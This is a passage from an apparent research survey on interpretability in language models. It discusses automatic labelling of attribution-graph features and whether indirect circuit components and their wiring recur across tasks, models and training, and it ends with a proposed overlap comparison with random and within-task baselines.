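Labeled supernodes clearly did better than both controls. With Austin as the target, they did about as well as human labels, succeeding for 40 of 49 other states, compared with 38. But these rates count the best of several combinations of supernodes and strengths for each pair. Many combinations include features for the answer itself, which can raise the answer's logit directly, so a successful swap doesn't show that the label of an intermediate feature, such as "Texas", is right. Swapping only the intermediate features is a better test of an indirect contributor.

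In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the text that activates a neuron and the words it directly promotes give too local a picture of what it does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons' activity only in the first three layers. *ADAG* instead describes each neuron by how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer, including through later layers. This suits many indirect contributors, but like the version of RelP that treats attention weights as constants, it misses those that act only by changing where a later head attends.

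The team scored descriptions by asking a language model to predict these contributions from the description alone. For eight groups of neurons in the state capitals task, predictions from human and automatic descriptions had almost the same average correlation with the real input contributions (0.78 and 0.77). For output contributions, the automatic descriptions had a higher correlation (0.81) than the human ones (0.65). *ADAG* keeps the best-scoring of several descriptions it generates, which may have given it an advantage.

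The simplest approach is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* for about five cents per small graph. They tested whether a model could use the description of a group, or supernode, to pick out which one of ten features belonged to it. The model succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. Because the model saw only written descriptions of the features, a group whose members have similar descriptions can score well even if those members do different jobs in the circuit.

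A second test is more relevant to indirect contributors. The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the computation. The method uses activating text and promoted words but not the graph's edges, so it lacks the evidence that would distinguish a "6 + 9" feature from a "sum ends in 5" feature.

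## Whether the same indirect patterns recur across circuits

Researchers have mapped most circuits one task at a time. If the same indirect contributors also serve other tasks, we can learn something from each circuit about behaviors that nobody has studied yet. Two circuits can resemble each other in their components, the roles those components play, or the links between them, and each kind of resemblance needs different evidence.

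| What recurs | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Components | One induction head serves two tasks | The head matters in both tasks, and not just because every task needs it |
| Roles | Different heads detect repeated words in two models | The heads behave alike in tests that don't depend on the task |
| Wiring | In two tasks, a detector changes the queries of a later copying head | Patching that link has the expected effect in both tasks |

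Two tasks may use the same heads but link them differently, or use the same arrangement of links with different heads.

### The indirect object circuit on a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* makes the most detailed case that circuits share components. The researchers first used path patching to trace the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, then did the same for a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt for this task gives a worked example, describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and asks for the color of the pencil. The model always answers with one of the three colors.

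Of the 32 heads that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. In both tasks, duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 respond to a repeated word (the second "John" in one task and the second "pencil" in the other). The mover heads that then copy the answer are also mostly the same in both tasks, and 15.14 and 16.15 are among the most important.

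The circuits differ in the step between detecting the repeated word and copying the answer. In the indirect object task, three inhibition heads (the counterparts of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads) steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) bring information about the object the question is about to the last token and so steer the movers towards its color. Blocking these heads' attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

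These two groups make up six of the seven heads that the circuits don't share, and the seventh is a negative mover. Both groups act mainly by changing the movers' queries, so most of the unshared heads are indirect contributors. The duplicate-token and induction heads, which are among the 25 shared heads, also contribute indirectly.

### Repairing the second task

The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects but did not help. They attended to right and wrong colors alike, and patching them raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The researchers forced these heads to attend equally to the two wrong colors to see whether they could still steer the movers, and did the same with the negative mover.

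| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its share of the improvement is a direct effect. The result for the inhibition heads is better evidence of how the components are connected. When the researchers changed these heads, the movers' average attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7%, and the movers' contributions to the right answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head also affected the logits directly, but not by enough to explain the gain.

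This is good evidence that the link from the inhibition heads to the movers works for colors as well as names. It doesn't show that the model uses the link in Colored Objects, because the researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, and the link carried no useful signal in the normal run.

### Other tasks and larger models

The researchers picked Colored Objects partly because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the indirect object task's, so the 78% figure is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks in the same model: the greater-than task and completing sentences such as "The capital of France is".

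| Task | Components in circuit | Shared with indirect object | Shared with Colored Objects | Mostly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 18 | 3 | 4 | Induction heads |
| Capitals | 16 | 4 | 4 | Mover heads |

These overlaps are 17% to 25% of the smaller circuit. The 78% is a share of all heads in either circuit. By that measure, the greater-than and indirect object tasks share only about 7% of their heads.

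The two comparison tasks share different parts of the circuit. For greater-than, the shared induction heads supply the start year to later MLP blocks, so they contribute mainly indirectly. For capitals, the shared heads write the answer directly, and the earlier steps depend on MLP blocks that the other circuits don't use. This is the closest the study comes to separating direct from indirect overlap, but each comparison involves only three or four shared components.

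Overlap also fell in larger models. Five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the ten indirect object heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as movers or negative movers on Colored Objects, although they were not among the most important heads there. A role can therefore recur even if the leading heads change. This test covered only direct contributors, so it doesn't show whether the upstream heads also change with scale.

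### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that a shared component need not mean a shared method, since every task may need it. They tested this on addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colors, and two sets of science questions called ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For the task circuits described earlier, which keep the components that recur across examples, they asked two questions:

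- **Consistency:** how much of each example's own circuit belongs to the task's circuit?
- **Specificity:** how much more accuracy does a task lose when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed?

The table gives the median for consistency and the average for specificity.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
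| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. This small gap is consistent with the circuits' overlap of 0.56 between tasks. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

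Circuits for different tasks share components partly because there are few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two circuits with 22 blocks and two heads each must share at least 18 blocks, so their overlap is at least 0.6. The lowest overlap between any two tasks in the Gemma models was 0.62.

The small specificity gap has a similar explanation in these models. Removing more than 20 of 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any task, whatever the remaining heads do. The gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where heads make up half or more of each circuit, but those circuits still contain more than half of the MLP blocks. The result is therefore a strong reason for caution about counting shared MLP blocks, but weaker evidence against the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium, which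 counted only heads and was much higher than the overlap with unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani also separated each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, this time using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. However, removing those exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks.

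### What the shared components do

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Random selection would almost never put even one head in all six circuits, so the shared heads need an explanation. Li and Subramani looked at where they attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task:

- **Head 10 in layer 4** puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend to this marker when they have little to copy.
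- **Head 18 in layer 15** puts 74% on the body of the prompt. It favors the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect object task.
- **Head 21 in layer 9** divides its attention between the start marker and the body. In multiple-choice tasks, it favors the answer labels.

Head 18 could be collecting whatever the current task requires, which would be a shared role. Attention patterns alone can't show what the head writes or which later components read its output, so we don't know whether it contributes directly or indirectly to the model's output. The researchers did not analyze the 14 MLP blocks.

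They also repeated the tests on features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. The features had an average consistency of 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for heads and MLP blocks. They were about as specific as neurons, though the circuits needed only a tenth as many features as neurons. This preliminary result covers one model, so it doesn't rule out features that are both consistent and specific in other models.

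Low consistency across examples doesn't rule out a common mechanism, as the indirect object task shows. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary. A feature for "John" and one for "Tom" could have the same role and the same kind of links, but counting repeated features would miss that similarity.

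### Overlap needs an upper and a lower reference point

Even circuits for versions of one task differ considerably. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter of prompts and compared the top 5% of links in each circuit. The average overlap between versions of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. An overlap of 0.5 between different tasks could therefore be as high as the overlap within a single task.

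Moderate overlap also doesn't guarantee that one circuit can replace another. In one test from the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to keep track of which items belonged together. On one version of the task, that version's own circuit preserved 93% of the model's performance, while the circuit from another version preserved only 39%, although the two circuits shared 46% of their links.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data as a baseline. In Gemma 3 12B, circuits for different judging tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from the two halves of a single task overlapped at least as much, so the sharing between tasks did not result from noisy samples. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 27B, circuits for different tasks used largely the same components but overlapped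 less in the links between them.

A better test of shared function is to run one task using another task's circuit. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this in five models. They kept the top 2.5% of links from task B at their clean values, gave all other links corrupted values, and ran the prompts from task A. The score was

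(mixed − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer in that run. A score of 1 means that task B's links are enough for task A, and 0 means they don't help.

Circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words were similar, despite the different tokens. Circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out in words were less alike, even though both tasks used the same expressions. Circuits for arithmetic and grammar mostly failed on each other's tasks. So did the circuits for two parsing tasks, one asking which part of an expression to calculate first and the other asking for the head word of a phrase.

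These results seem to conflict with Li and Subramani's. Both studies used EAP-IG, but one compared links and tested whether a circuit is enough for a task, while the other compared components and tested what happens without them. The results may differ because different tasks send information through many of the same components by different links. Testing both measures on the same tasks would show whether this is right.

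Kisako and colleagues also found that circuit size affects how much sharing appears. When they kept only as many links as each task needed, the spelling-out circuits became less useful for other tasks. Fixed-size circuits may therefore include links that a task doesn't need, which makes sharing look more common. They also warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few shared links may produce much of the circuits' effect. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports such a case for seven tasks about ordered sets, such as months, weekdays and musical notes. In a Qwen model, circuits with little overlap still supported repairs from one task to another.

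### Roles and wiring across training and scale

Different heads can also take over a role as training continues. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for the indirect object task and three others through 300 billion tokens of training. They used public checkpoints from the Pythia family of models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

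In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 specialized in the next item of a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance stayed roughly stable. Tests of what the heads do suggest that the same roles continued, though someone comparing only head numbers would conclude that the mechanism had changed.

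Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to test the links between the roles. For each step of the indirect object circuit, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the same receiver. Name movers and copy suppression heads (the report's negative name movers) accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the logits. The share was generally above 50% for the links from S-inhibition heads to the final heads, and from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads. These shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

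There were exceptions. The 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, did not use duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's logit, and GPT-2 medium's negative mover also lowers the wrong name's logit. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding heads hurt performance by lowering the right name's logit. Heads that behave the same way can therefore help or hurt performance on a task.

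This is the best evidence here that indirect wiring can persist while individual heads change, but the team was looking for a known pattern. A head counted only if it passed a test for its expected role and affected the task, and with a share of 50%, many links could fall outside the pattern. All the Pythia models were also trained on the same data, which could make them more alike than models from different developers.

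The same arrangement appears outside this family. In Chinchilla, a head that attends to the correct answer's text changes the queries of later heads that copy that answer's letter. The content gatherers in GPT-2 medium work similarly and take their name from the Chinchilla study. In all these tasks, the model has to choose among items in the prompt, and the researchers found the pattern by tracing what feeds into the copying heads' queries. The pattern may be common in such tasks without being common in general. The greater-than circuit, for example, relies mainly on MLP blocks to compare the numbers.

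### Patterns in attribution graphs

Researchers can use attribution graphs to look for recurring patterns among features. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

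In the 12-layer models, features were mostly language-specific in early layers, more multilingual in the middle and more language-specific again near the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English and in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in a four-layer model. The attribution graphs showed a similar arrangement for several types of sentence, in which late features that control the output language get language information from early features and token embeddings. The early features can therefore affect the predicted word indirectly.

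Harrasse and colleagues could suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of late features. This confirms that the late features affect the output language, but it doesn't test the links from the early features. The graphs came from cross-layer transcoders, which can merge steps that the model performs separately. Repeating the comparison with per-layer transcoders would show whether the arrangement depends on the type of transcoder.

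Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the structure of a graph can reveal a mistake. They used per-layer transcoders to build one graph for each step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A classifier then predicted whether each step was wrong, using statistics such as the number of active features, their influence and how densely they were connected. The table shows the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%.

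| Training task | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Within each task, the classifier outperformed every other method tested. On arithmetic, the best alternative scored 76.5%. But the classifier transferred poorly, especially to and from word problems, so the signs of error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on word problems, which shows that one classifier can learn several different patterns.

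These patterns also depend less on connections than one might expect from the word "structure". Removing the statistics about connections lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrected a mistake by switching off a multiplication feature in the last layer. A feature there has no later MLP block to act through, so the correction provides no evidence about whether indirect patterns recur.

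*Risk and Refusal* (2026) comes closer to a search for recurring patterns. It combines graphs from 20 responses that three small models gave to messages about suicidal thoughts, then matches concepts that appear in several responses. The paper calls the combined graphs descriptive, not causal. One of the models had no transcoders, so the researchers used a related model to analyze its responses. The method can show that a concept recurs, but not that it affects the same later features each time.

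### A comparison that could settle the question

None of these studies divides its overlap figures into direct and indirect contributors. Researchers could do so as follows:

1. Choose the pairs of tasks beforehand. Some should need similar steps but use different wording, and others should have similar wording but need different steps.
2. Measure every component's direct and total effects on each task, with both noising and denoising. Make separate lists of the main direct and indirect contributors.
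3. For each list, measure the overlap between tasks and between two halves of the prompts for one task.
4. Draw random lists with the same number of heads and MLP blocks from each layer, and measure their overlap too.

The overlap can then be adjusted for both reference points:

(between tasks − random) / (within one task − random)

The table shows why this matters, using made-up values.

| Contributors | Between tasks | Random | Within one task | Adjusted |
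|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Indirect | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The direct contributors overlap more before the adjustment and less after it. This could easily happen in a real model, because direct contributors tend to be in the last few layers, where random lists are drawn from fewer components and so overlap more by chance. Matching the lists by layer and type would also remove the overlap that comes from having few MLP blocks. Components that every task needs could still score high, so researchers should ablate the shared ones and check whether performance on unrelated tasks drops just as much.

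Testing whether two tasks use the same connections between heads requires a different control. Researchers could patch the same connection in both tasks and compare the effect with that of patching connections between random heads in the same layers. For an experiment like the Colored Objects repair, they could force random heads from those layers to attend to the wrong colors as a control.

Researchers could count how often a pattern occurs in attribution graphs, then compare that with its count after shuffling the edges while keeping each node's layer and its number of incoming and outgoing edges. Without this control, a chain from an early feature through a middle one to the output would be weak evidence, since such chains occur in almost any graph where later layers read from earlier ones. The graphs would also need to include effects on attention. With frozen attention weights, even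 a complete search would miss a detector that changes where a later copying head attends, which is the indirect pattern with the most support so far.
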